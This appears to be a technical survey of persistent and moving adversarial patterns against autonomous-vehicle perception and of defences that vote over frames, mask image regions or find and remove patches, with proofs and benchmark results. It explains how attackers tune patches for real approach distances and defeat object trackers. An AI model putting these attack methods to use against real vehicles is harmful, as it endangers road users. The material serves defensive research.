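# Defences against persistent and moving adversarial patterns in autonomous driving perception, and how they are tested

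## Persistent and moving adversarial patterns and the perception systems they target

An adversarial pattern is an image or texture in the physical world designed to cause an error in a perception model, the software that turns a vehicle's camera images into a description of the road. It may be printed, spray-painted, shown on a screen or projected. A patch is a pattern that covers only a limited area, such as a sticker. The object that bears a pattern (a traffic sign, a car, a pedestrian's T-shirt) is its carrier. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes patterns that hid pedestrians from detection software, patterns that changed how it read traffic signs, and road posters that made it detect obstacles where there were none.

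A vehicle's camera takes 20 or 30 frames a second, so software can use the other frames to override an error that lasts for only one or two. This protection is weaker against a persistent pattern, which stays visible for all or most of an encounter and so affects later frames too. A dynamic pattern moves with its carrier or changes its content during the encounter. A pattern can have just one of these properties, as with a sticker on a stop sign, which is persistent but never moves, or a flash from a projector, which is dynamic but may last only half a second.

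### From camera frame to driving decision

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, divides the standard driving software into perception, planning and control. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, so a perception error can make the vehicle fail to brake.

Perception starts with an object detector, which processes a single frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a label (such as "stop sign") and a confidence score. Many experiments use detectors of the YOLO ("you only look once") family, which lay a grid over the image. In YOLOv2, an early version, every grid cell proposes five boxes. The software drops boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. Several boxes usually remain around the same object, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps only the highest-scoring one. This step is becoming optional.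 *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a detector with a second output branch that returns at most 300 boxes per image without non-maximum suppression.

A tracker then links the boxes for each object across frames into a track. For every track, a Kalman filter (a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy measurements) predicts where the next box should lie. The tracker matches new boxes to these predictions by their overlap and corrects its estimates. A new track starts only after the detector has found the object in H consecutive frames, which screens out brief false detections. It ends only after R frames without a matching box, so brief misses don't end it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommended 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really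 Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists lower values for other designs, with H and R at 4 and 6 frames for Baidu's Apollo, 3 and 5 for Autoware.AI, and 4 and 40 for a research design.

Tracks feed a prediction module, which estimates where each object will go, and a planner, which chooses a path and a speed. The documentation of Autoware, an open-source driving stack, shows the same chain plus an interpolator, which uses the tracker's output to keep an object in the list when the detector's output briefly stops. This modular design is still the default in Autoware 2.0.0, although its developers plan a learned system that replaces much of the chain.

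Many vehicles also carry radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software can merge the sensors' raw data before detection (early fusion) or compare each sensor's detections (late fusion), for instance by projecting a lidar bounding box into the camera image and checking whether it overlaps the camera's box. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can then also target the rule for settling disagreements between sensors.

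### How a pattern enters the image

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) gives the usual formula for a patched image. With a term for physical conditions, which Zhu, Zhou and colleagues include in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), it reads:

x′ = M ⊙ t(p) + (1 − M) ⊙ x

Here x is the clean image and p is the pattern as designed. The transformation t covers all changes to the pattern between the design and the camera sensor, including scaling with distance, rotation, and changes in viewpoint and lighting. M is a mask with ones where the pattern appears and zeros elsewhere, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The resulting image shows the transformed pattern inside the mask and the original scene everywhere else. As a vehicle approaches the pattern, both t and M change with every frame.

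The attacker chooses p but has little control over t. A patch tuned to one photograph tends to fail outdoors because distance and light distort the features that misled the detector. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation. A program pastes the current patch into a training image at a random size, angle and brightness, runs the detector, measures how far the output is from the attacker's goal, and adjusts the patch's pixels to reduce the gap. After many rounds, the patch works tolerably under many conditions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), for example, averages over random rotation, scaling, brightness, contrast and noise.

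The distances the program samples matter a good deal. An object of height L at distance D appears in the image with height s = fL/D, where f is the camera's focal length. If a car approaches at constant speed v and its camera takes η frames per second, the density of frames at apparent size s is ηfL/(vs²). Halving the apparent size quadruples the density, so most frames of an approach show a small sign. Wang and colleagues found that earlier attack designs sampled sizes uniformly, as if large and small views were equally common.

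A single pattern that has to work in every view is also weaker than one computed separately for each frame. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests attacks on planners that use one learned model to turn sensor data into a path. It reports a collision rate of 13.6% for one patch shared by all frames, compared with 38.4% for direct changes to the pixels of each frame.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, while a misclassification attack makes it assign the wrong label. One way to hide a pedestrian is to lower the confidence of every "person" box until it falls below the detection threshold, the formulation used in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026). A misclassification attack may aim for one particular wrong label or accept any wrong label, and aiming for a particular one is harder.

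Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, distinguish white-box attackers, who know the model's structure and parameters, from black-box attackers, who have little more than its outputs. They use "grey-box" for an attacker who builds a pattern on one model and uses it against another, while other researchers use the term for any attacker with partial knowledge.

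Patterns can transfer between models. Zhu and colleagues optimised a patch on two detectors and tested it on a third, SSD, using mean average precision (mAP), a standard accuracy score for detectors. On a common image collection, SSD scored 32.1% with the adversarial patch and 56.9% with a plain grey one. The grey patch serves as a control because any patch lowers accuracy somewhat by covering part of the object.

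An adaptive attack requires knowledge of the defence as well as the detector, because its designer optimises the pattern to beat both. A test that uses only patterns from before the defence was published is easier to pass than one that uses adaptive attacks.

### What stays in view, and what moves

The patterns in this field can be classified by whether they stay in view for most of the encounter and by whether the carrier, the displayed content, both or neither moves.

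A sticker on a stop sign is the simplest case. Neither the sign nor the pattern on it moves, and the pattern grows in the image as the car approaches, until the sign leaves the frame. Tests do not always reproduce this. *RACF* (2026) overlays a patch on a stop sign only after the detector has found the sign reliably, and for 0.5 to 3 seconds at a time. Software that compares frames can therefore use earlier frames without the patch, which it would not have with a real sticker.

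A texture on clothing or bodywork stays the same while the person or vehicle carrying it moves. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts patches with textures that cover a whole vehicle, which attackers use to cope with changing viewpoints. A moving carrier can also keep pace with the car it targets. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, put it on the T-shirts of simulated pedestrians and counted how often a car came to a full stop for the nonexistent sign. One pedestrian never caused a full stop in ten runs, standing or walking. Two pedestrians, each wearing half of the pattern, caused none in ten runs when they stood still, but five in ten runs when they walked along with the car and stayed in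 view.

In the controls, the same flower without adversarial changes stopped the car in three of ten runs with the walking pair, and plain shirts stopped it in one. With so few runs, the difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of motion and time in view than for the effect of the optimised pattern.

A screen on a car allows both carrier and content to change. In one of two early studies that established the idea, *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached screens to the back and side of a parked car in an underground garage and filmed it from four metres away. They computed patches for different camera angles, with full knowledge of the detector (YOLOv2), and switched between them by hand as the camera moved. The study's best-known result,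 misleading the detector in up to 90% of frames, came from the side view with one unchanging patch. Adding a second patch there cut the success rate to 12%. From behind, switching between two patches raised the best result from 74% to 81%, but using three or four made it worse. Over a full quarter circle, the best result was 80%. It fell to 72% with patches designed to avoid the labels "bus" and "truck" as well as "car", under a stricter count that required all three to be absent. The stricter count matters because a planner can still avoid hitting a car that is labelled as a truck.

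In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) displayed adversarial patches on a seven-inch screen mounted on a small robot car, to make a second robot car misread a nearby traffic sign as a stop sign without touching the sign itself. The attackers again knew the detector, a version of YOLOv5, and prepared one patch for each of three distance ranges. Their optimisation also rewarded a false box that overlapped the real sign, so that a check against lidar would find a solid object in the right place.

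| Sign that the detector should read | Switched patches | One fixed patch on the screen | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% |

These figures are shares of frames, with about 1,000 frames per sign. Without a patch, the error never occurred. Switching added 3 to 10 percentage points. The screen mattered more than the switching, and so did a small network the researchers trained to imitate how the screen's colours look to a camera. Patches made without this network worked in simulation but failed completely on the real screen.

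The fourth case is projected light. Chahe and colleagues describe an earlier method in which a projector casts the pattern onto an object. The attacker can switch it off at will, leaving no trace. Gupta and Passerone add flickering LEDs, which put stripes into the camera image but have no effect visible to people, and reflective patches, which act only under a car's headlights at night. The attacker controls how long a projected or LED pattern persists, while the effect of a reflective patch depends on the victim's headlights.

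### Counting success

The attack success rate is the share of cases in which an attack achieves its aim. A case may be a frame, an object or a whole drive, and choosing a different unit can reverse an evaluation's conclusion.

Two patterns that hide a stop sign in the same share of frames can have different effects on the car, depending on which frames they affect. In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a stop sign at 40 km/h with a camera running at 20 frames per second. Its tracker starts a track after 4 detections and ends it after 6 consecutive misses. If a pattern hides the sign in only the first 70 of the last 100 frames before the stop line, the detector finds the sign in the next few frames, and the car still has about 14 metres, enough for a firm stop. If another pattern hides the sign in the last 70 frames, the track ends six frames into the gap, before the car has begun to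 brake, and the car runs the sign. Both patterns succeed in 70% of frames. A pattern that hides the sign in five of every six frames succeeds in 83% of them but never breaks an existing track.

Wang and colleagues printed full-size stop signs with published attack designs, filmed them along a driver's approach from 45 to 4 metres away, and fed the measured miss rates into a simulator with a tracker, planner and controller. The strongest attack, on YOLOv2, fooled the detector in 71.2% of frames, averaged over nine distance bands. Five of those bands lie beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 missed the clean sign too. Between 5 and 10 metres, the attack hid the sign in only 10% of frames. No attack made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it handled a clean sign correctly.

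They then redesigned the patch for the sizes seen in a real approach and the distances at which the car can still stop. The average rose from 71.2% to 87.8%, but within the critical distances it rose from 33.1% to 84.6%. At 25 mph (40 km/h), the car ran the sign in all ten trials. The simulator dropped detections at random, frame by frame. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, because neighbouring frames look alike, so the simulation may understate how often a given miss rate breaks a track.

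Jia and colleagues examined how tracking affects these attacks. With R at 60 frames, a hiding attack has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. Even if it succeeds 98% of the time per frame, and misses are independent, the detector misses the object throughout a given 60-frame stretch only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). They also found that a pattern can exploit the tracker by shifting the box sideways instead of deleting it. This gives the track a false velocity, and on recorded video two to three fooled frames were enough on average to drag the track off the object. The false track can then survive for up to R frames, so a larger R can also prolong the error.

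Later work has moved towards measures that take time into account. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the share of frames in which the attack succeeds over whole crosswalk runs, which was 78.5–89.1% on the model used to design the patch and 64.7–79.4% on other models. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) counts the trials in which a vehicle stops for a false sign. It attributes the difference between two attacks mainly to range, since one worked from 30 metres and the other only from about 15.

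In closed-loop simulation, perception errors change how the vehicle drives, which changes what its camera records next. Small early errors can grow, and runs drift even without an attack. *ReasonBreak* (2026) therefore subtracts the deviation of an attack-free run and counts an attack as successful only if the average excess over a stretch of consecutive steps is above a threshold.

Defences require their own metrics. The true positive rate is the share of attacked cases in which a defence raises an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases in which it does so. The unit matters because, at 20 frames per second, a false positive rate of 1% per frame means a false alarm every five seconds on average. Another metric is how much the defence lowers the detector's mAP on clean images.

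### Where a defence can act

A defence can intervene at five places along the chain. Two defences that act on the model differ in how they depend on time. *PBCAT* (2025) trains the detector on images that already contain patches, and the trained detector treats every frame alike. *AdROD* (2026) describes an ensemble defence, and one version must collect enough frames to track the sign before it can work.

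| Place | What the defence does | What has to be true about time |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Finds the pattern and blanks or repaints it before detection | Nothing about other frames, but each frame must give the pattern away by itself, and a pattern that escapes once may escape in every similar frame |
| Model | Trains the detector on patched images, or uses several detectors, sometimes chosen at random | For training, nothing; for random choice, a pattern that beats one draw must fail against enough of the later ones |
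| Detector output | Compares detections from several frames or takes a vote among them | Enough of those frames are free of the pattern's effect |
| Track | Carries an object through gaps, or checks that it moves as its label implies | Gaps end before the track does; a motion check needs long enough to observe the movement |
| Other sensors | Compares the camera with lidar, radar or a second camera | The measurements belong to the same moment; no clean earlier frame is necessary, but the pattern must not mislead all the sensors together |

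## What can be proved about voting over frames and masking parts of an image

Temporal filtering accepts or rejects a detection based on what the detector found in several frames. Its value against an adversarial pattern depends equally on how often the pattern fools the detector and on whether those errors are scattered or come in long runs.

### Why thirty frames can be worth no more than one

Suppose that software accepts a stop sign once the detector has found it in any three frames, and that a pattern hides the sign in 78% of frames. The detector then finds the sign with probability 0.22 in each frame. If frames fail independently, the number of detections in n frames follows a binomial distribution. The probability of confirming the sign is one minus the probabilities of zero, one and two detections:

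P(n) = 1 − 0.78ⁿ − n(0.22)(0.78ⁿ⁻¹) − ½n(n − 1)(0.22²)(0.78ⁿ⁻²)

For ten frames this gives 1 − 0.083 − 0.235 − 0.298, or about 0.38. For thirty frames, or 1.5 seconds at 20 frames per second, it gives 0.97, so a pattern with a 78% success rate per frame would almost always fail eventually.

Now suppose that the detector finds the sign in every frame of 22% of encounters and in no frame of the rest. The probability of confirming the sign is then 0.22, however long the approach. The attack's success rate per frame is 78% in both cases.

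Real encounters fall between these extremes. If thirty frames fall into six blocks of five, and each block fails or succeeds as a whole, the probability is 1 − 0.78⁶, or 0.77. With three blocks of ten, it is 0.53. If every pair of frames has correlation ρ, an average over n frames is only as reliable as an average over n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent frames. That number never exceeds 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.2, an average over any number of frames is no more reliable than an average over five independent ones.

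The probability also depends on the acceptance rule. If the three detections have to be consecutive, as they do for starting a track, it drops under independence to 0.07 for ten frames and 0.21 for thirty.

An unchanging texture causes correlated errors across frames because a detector is a fixed function that gives nearly the same output for nearly the same input. A car at 40 km/h moves about 56 centimetres between frames at 20 frames per second, which changes the apparent size of a sign 30 metres away by about 2%. Vibration and sensor noise can still flip the result when the confidence score is close to the threshold, but not when the pattern has pushed the score far below it. Expectation over transformation strengthens the effect by selecting a texture that works across the whole range of sizes and angles. A screen that switches patches with distance can cover the distances at which a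 single texture still fails.

*AdROD* includes a trace of a car's approach to a stop sign, with three published attack designs pasted digitally onto the sign. The undefended detector found the sign steadily from far away. Once the car came within the pattern's effective range, the detector mostly missed the sign for a sustained stretch, with occasional detections. The errors therefore clustered at the distances where the car has to brake.

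### A majority vote on alarms

A vote over frames can also decide whether someone has tampered with a sign. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) extends an earlier single-image check into such a vote, called VisionGuard\*. The check changes the image's brightness and runs the sign classifier on both versions. Adversarial stickers tend to lose their effect when the brightness changes, so the check flags the image if the two sets of class probabilities differ by a large amount. VisionGuard\* applies the check to the last T frames and calls the sign adversarial if at least half are flagged.

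The accompanying proof gives conditions under which the vote beats the single-frame check. Let p be the probability that the check is right on one frame, and L the number of frames. If the frames are independent and p is above 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) limits the probability of a wrong majority to 2exp(−L(2p − 1)²/2). That is smaller than the single-frame error, 1 − p, whenever

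L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

The formula gives 81 frames at p = 0.6 and 10 at p = 0.9. The paper's own examples, 40.24 and 4.69, are half of what its formula gives. The bound is conservative, since a vote over three independent frames raises the probability of a correct result from 0.6 to 0.65. However, p must exceed 0.5, because below that more frames make the vote less accurate.

This vote on alarms needs no clean frames, and a pattern that stays in view gives the check more chances to detect it. The same pattern can defeat a vote on labels. In the experiments, the classifier read attacked stop signs correctly in 1.6% of frames and attacked yield signs in 22.3%, so a majority of its labels would nearly always have been wrong. The main weakness of voting on alarms is that it assumes the frames are independent.

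Kaur and colleagues filmed clean and stickered signs with a smartphone at 30 frames per second, in videos of about 12 seconds that began about 15 metres away. They also applied the same voting method to two other single-frame checks. One measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of its training images, and the other tests whether removing noise changes the label. The table gives the share of frames with attacked signs that each check judged correctly.

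| Check | Attacked sign | Single frame | Vote over 30 frames | Vote over all past frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness (VisionGuard\*) | Stop | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Brightness (VisionGuard\*) | Speed limit 35 | 95.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Brightness (VisionGuard\*) | Yield | 86.3% | 90.2% | 83.3% |
| Feature distance | Yield | 34.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Noise removal | Speed limit 35 | 34.0% | 26.6% | 11.2% |

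In the last row, where single-frame accuracy is below 0.5, voting made a poor check nearly useless. The yield sign in the third row tests the assumption that frames fail independently. Under that assumption, with a single-frame accuracy of 86.3%, the bound limits the error of a 30-frame vote to less than 0.1%. The measured error was 9.8%, and it rose to 16.7% when the vote included all past frames. Differences between videos may explain some of this gap, but they also violate the assumption, because the frames of a difficult video tend to fail together.

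Voting over all past frames reduced false alarms on clean stop signs from 12.6% of frames to 7%, and on clean yield signs from 7.4% to zero. It adds about ten microseconds to the 18 milliseconds the check takes. But the experiments assume that a perfect tracker has already collected the frames showing one sign, and a hiding attack would prevent the tracker from doing so. The stickers tested also predate the defence. An adaptive attacker could optimise a sticker to keep its effect when the brightness changes. If the check then detected the sticker in fewer than half of the frames, the vote would classify the sign as clean.

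### Several models with the same weakness

The same arithmetic applies to an ensemble, with models in place of frames. Suppose that a pattern hides a sign from each of ten detectors with probability 0.728, and that detection by any one of them is enough. If the detectors failed independently, all ten would miss the sign in about 4% of frames (0.728¹⁰).

*AdROD* makes almost exactly this comparison. A single undefended detector failed in 72.8% of frames. Ten detectors generated without pressure to differ still failed in 70.5%, about the same as 1.1 independent detectors. Detectors trained on similar images learn similar features, so a pattern that exploits those features works on all of them, which is also why patterns transfer to models the attacker has never seen. When the researchers trained the ten to differ in both their weights and the way they scramble the input, the failure rate fell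 to 19.5%, still well above 4%. The number of voters is therefore a poor guide to an ensemble's strength unless we also measure how often they fail together.

### Limiting how far a patch can reach

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no pattern within stated limits can change the result. The proof does not rely on assumptions about independence. It covers attackers who know everything about the defence, so testing adaptive attacks is unnecessary.

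*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) first explains why small patches are so effective. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, got 99.9% of its predictions wrong on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, when attacked with patches covering 3% of the image. Such a network computes a grid of local features, each of which contributes evidence for every class, and then averages them. Each feature in ResNet-50 depends on a region 483 pixels wide, called its receptive field. The usual input image is only 224 pixels wide, so a patch anywhere can affect most features. The patch also produces a few extremely large values, which dominate the average.

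PatchGuard's remedy has two steps:

1. The defender uses a network with small receptive fields, for example 17 pixels wide. If the fields are w pixels wide and s pixels apart, a patch p pixels wide can touch at most ⌈(p + w − 1)/s⌉ of them along each axis. With fields 8 pixels apart, a 32-pixel patch reaches at most 6 × 6 = 36 features out of 676.
2. Before averaging, the software looks for a cluster of features with suspiciously strong evidence for one class and masks it.

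If the attacker then uses large feature values, they attract the mask, and if the values are small, they cannot outvote the remaining features. For some images the defender can prove that neither option changes the label. Restricting the network to small fragments of the image lowers its accuracy, however. For patches covering 2% of the image, PatchGuard's better version on ImageNet classified 54.6% of clean images correctly and had a proof for 26.0%.

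### Double masking, step by step

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) moved the masking from the features to the image, so the defence works with any classifier. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it is.

For an image of 224 × 224 pixels and a patch of up to 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the area, with six mask positions per axis, the method sets the step between masks at ⌈(224 − 32 + 1)/6⌉ = 33 pixels and the mask width at 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 on each axis, which makes 36 masks. Wherever the patch is in the image, at least one mask covers it completely.

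If the image shows a stop sign and a patch occupies pixels 70 to 101 on both axes, only the mask that starts at pixel 66 on both axes covers the patch completely.

1. The software makes 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classifies them. Suppose that the 35 copies in which part of the patch is still visible all come out as "speed limit", and the remaining one as "stop".
2. Because the labels disagree, the software examines the minority. It keeps that copy's mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second one, and classifies again. The patch is gone from all of these images, so all 36 come out as "stop". The software accepts a minority label if this second round is unanimous, and returns "stop".

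An attacker might instead fool only five of the 36 copies, making "speed limit" the minority label. In the second round for each of those five, one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the label "stop". Because the labels in that round disagree, the software rejects the minority label and returns the majority label, again "stop".

The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs (counting each mask paired with itself), and a pair hides at most 16% of the image. Checking them requires the clean image and its true label, so researchers do it on test collections and report the share of images that pass, called the certified rate. A vehicle on the road has neither the clean image nor the label, and if the pattern is persistent, it may never see the sign without it. The certified rate therefore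 estimates how often the guarantee holds on similar images, but doesn't show whether it holds for the current frame.

With a modern classifier, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. It provably labelled 62.1% correctly against a patch covering 2% of the image. This certified rate fell to 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and to 20.5% for one covering a quarter of the image. In a test on 500 images, splitting one 2% patch into two 1% patches lowered the certified rate from 63.2% to 45.8%.

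### From labels to boxes

PatchCleanser protects the label of a whole image, but not a detector's boxes. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to hiding attacks. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it blanks out one side of the image and runs an ordinary detector on the other, then swaps them, which makes 120 masked images in total. Any line that misses the patch leaves one side without it, and the defender does not have to guess the patch's size or shape.

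The detector now finds many objects several times, sometimes only in part. The software discards a box from a masked image if a box from the full image covers more than 60% of it, and merges the remaining boxes that overlap closely. An attacker could create a box in the full image to displace a correct one, but that box would have to cover more than 60% of the correct box and therefore part of the object. If the correct box lies inside the object and covers half of it, the final output is certain to cover at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the object.

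The table shows the share of real objects with a proof against one square patch covering 1% of the image. A "far" patch is more than 10% of the image's height and width away from the object. VOC and COCO contain everyday photographs, and KITTI contains driving images.

| Images | mAP without and with the defence | Patch far away | Patch nearby | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 94.3% / 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
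| COCO | 70.3% / 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| KITTI | 93.2% / 92.9% | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |

These rates were well above those of DetectorGuard, the only earlier certified defence against hiding attacks, which reached 24.2%, 8.3% and 0.7% on KITTI. But stickers on signs, patterned shirts and screens on cars all belong in the last column, where nine of ten objects in driving images have no proof. This is partly because a patch of this size can completely cover a small object, which no detector could then find. In COCO, 47.2% of objects are smaller than the patch.

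The guarantee also doesn't ensure an accurate box. The rates count an object as protected if any box with the right label touches it, even a box around the whole image. The box may therefore overlap too little with a tracker's prediction to continue the track. A stricter guarantee, which also limits the box's size, has been proved only for distant patches, and covers 48.3% of objects in VOC and 37.8% in COCO.

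### What persistence changes, and what falls outside

A certificate covers one frame and holds for every possible content of the patch. It does not depend on earlier frames, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping a pattern in view, moving it or changing it between frames. If the proof holds for each frame of an approach, the result is correct in all of them, regardless of any correlation between frames. However, frames without a proof tend to be consecutive, because whatever makes one frame difficult, such as a small and distant sign, usually affects neighbouring frames too.

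The guarantee holds only within the stated limits, and several patterns from the previous section fall outside them. The standard proofs cover one patch, but the pedestrians who each wore half of a pattern carried two between them. Xiang and colleagues tried ObjectSeeker with pairs of masks against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, they could certify 5.1% of objects with patches on them, a figure based on only a small sample of the possible patch positions. ObjectSeeker's proof also doesn't cover a false stop sign, because it applies to attacks that hide objects, not to those that cause false detections. The stripes from flickering LEDs fall outside the proofs because they aren't confined to a patch.

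A pattern that covers a whole car exceeds the size limit at close range. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image of 1280 × 720, the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.4 metres high takes up more than 1% of the image at any distance below about 16 metres. Proofs for larger patches exist, but a mask large enough to remove the pattern also removes the car. A person can still recognise a strangely painted car by its outline, wheels and shadow, but the proof doesn't take these cues into account because it allows the attacker to set every pixel in the region to any value. A patterned shirt covers less of the object, but a half-image mask that removes the whole shirt usually leaves the detector only the head or the legs from which to recognise a pedestrian.

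### Certified work in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work extends certificates for classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) comes closer to detection by applying double masking to classifiers that name several objects in one image, though without locating them. *CertMask* (2025) addresses how the masks should cover the image, and *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) uses convex optimisation to verify robustness to patches. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certification after deployment, for images that already carry a patch, as they would for a car facing a persistent pattern.

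Some defences guarantee only a warning when a patch causes harm, not a correct label. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, describe one that can certify images the classifier gets wrong even without a patch, which earlier methods of this kind could not. Warnings are easier to guarantee than correct labels. In the PatchCleanser experiments, an older warning-only method certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for double masking. But *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that such systems often have to use their fallback. In a car, a persistent pattern could trigger the warning in frame after frame, leaving the fallback to handle the whole encounter.

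*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a benchmark study, names strict assumptions about the attacker and fixed limits on the size and number of patches as the main restrictions of certified defences. Running time also restricts their use in vehicles.

### The cost of running the detector a hundred times

PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per image in its most accurate setting. A camera running at 20 frames per second takes 13 more frames in that time. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified rate was 44.3% instead of about 62%.

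ObjectSeeker has to run the detector on every masked image. In the comparison in *AdROD*, it took 96.6 times as long as the plain detector, longer than any other defence measured. The embedded computer in that study runs the plain detector at 66.9 frames per second. At the same ratio, ObjectSeeker would take about 1.4 seconds per frame on that computer, and a car at 40 km/h travels 16 metres in that time. Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds by using 10 lines per direction instead of 30, smaller images and eight graphics processors in parallel. The certified rate for distant patches on VOC hardly changed, but few cars have eight graphics processors available for one camera.

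They also suggest applying the defence to only some of the frames. This suits a persistent pattern better than a brief one, which could appear and disappear between two checks. The tracker would have to retain the object between checks, which is about 29 frames at 1.4 seconds per check and 20 frames per second. A tracker that keeps a lost object for 40 or 60 frames can do this, but Apollo's limit of 6 frames is too short.

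## Image benchmarks of methods that find and remove patches

ObjectSeeker runs the detector on 120 masked images because the defender does not know where the patch is. Other methods need less computation because they search the image for the patch, blank it out and run the detector once. No proof guarantees that the search succeeds, so the evidence for these methods comes from tests, mostly on photographs with digitally added patches. Related methods leave the image unchanged and train the detector to ignore patches.

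### Looking for dense texture

Many adversarial patches look like coloured static, with sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this to locate them. Their method, LGS, has four steps:

1. At every pixel, the software measures how steeply the image changes horizontally and vertically, and combines the two into a gradient magnitude, √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²). It rescales the results so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest 1.
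2. It divides this map into overlapping blocks of 15 × 15 pixels.
3. It keeps a block only if its mean gradient exceeds 0.1, and sets the others to zero. A single edge rarely reaches that mean, but dense texture does.
4. It multiplies each pixel by 1 − λg, where g is the remaining gradient and λ sets the strength. At λ = 2.3, every pixel with g above 0.43 turns black.

On ImageNet, a patch covering 2% of the image cut a classifier's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and LGS restored it to 70.9%. LGS also lowered accuracy on clean images to 71.1%, because ordinary objects have dense texture too. The patches in this test were near the image border, where they seldom covered the object. A sticker on a stop sign is harder to handle, because removing it also removes part of the sign.

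*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes Jedi as looking for high entropy instead of steep gradients. The entropy of a small window is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of its pixels with brightness i. It is zero for a blank wall and 8 bits if all 256 brightness levels are equally common. High entropy and steep gradients don't always occur together. A black-and-white checkerboard has the steepest possible gradients but an entropy of only 1 bit, while a slow fade from black to white has high entropy and small gradients. Jedi passes the high-entropy spots to an autoencoder, a network that here completes them into a whole patch region. Jedi then fills the region from the edge inwards with weighted averages of the surrounding pixels.

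SAC ("segment and complete") replaces the hand-written rule with a trained network that marks each pixel as patch or background. A second step turns this rough mask into a complete patch shape. *AdROD* notes that SAC is designed mainly for square patches with fine texture.

### Learning what to mask

Chiang, Chan and Wu (2021), in *Adversarial Pixel Masking*, trained a mask network together with an attacker. The network g takes a patched image x′ and returns a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, by which the software multiplies the image before passing it to the detector f. Training looks for network parameters ξ that solve

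min over ξ of E[ max over p of L( f(x′ ⊙ g(x′; ξ)), y ) ]

where p is the patch, y the correct boxes and L the detector's error. For each training image, the program first improves the patch for a few steps against the mask network and detector together, then adjusts the mask network to reduce the damage. The detector's own parameters stay fixed at first, so the mask network can reduce the error only by hiding the patch.

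Ordinary adversarial training solves the same problem by adjusting the detector instead of using a mask. Chiang and colleagues compared the two methods on INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, with a patch on every person. They trained both with patches optimised for 30 steps, and let the detector's parameters change in the later part of the mask training. The table gives mAP in per cent.

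| Patch at test time | No defence | LGS | Adversarial training | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 87.8 |
| Random noise | 84.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 | 92.2 |
| Optimised for 10 steps | 6.0 | 78.1 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| Optimised for 30 steps | 0.5 | 75.4 | 77.8 | 89.4 |
| Optimised for 100 steps | 0.0 | 73.3 | 48.6 | 88.3 |

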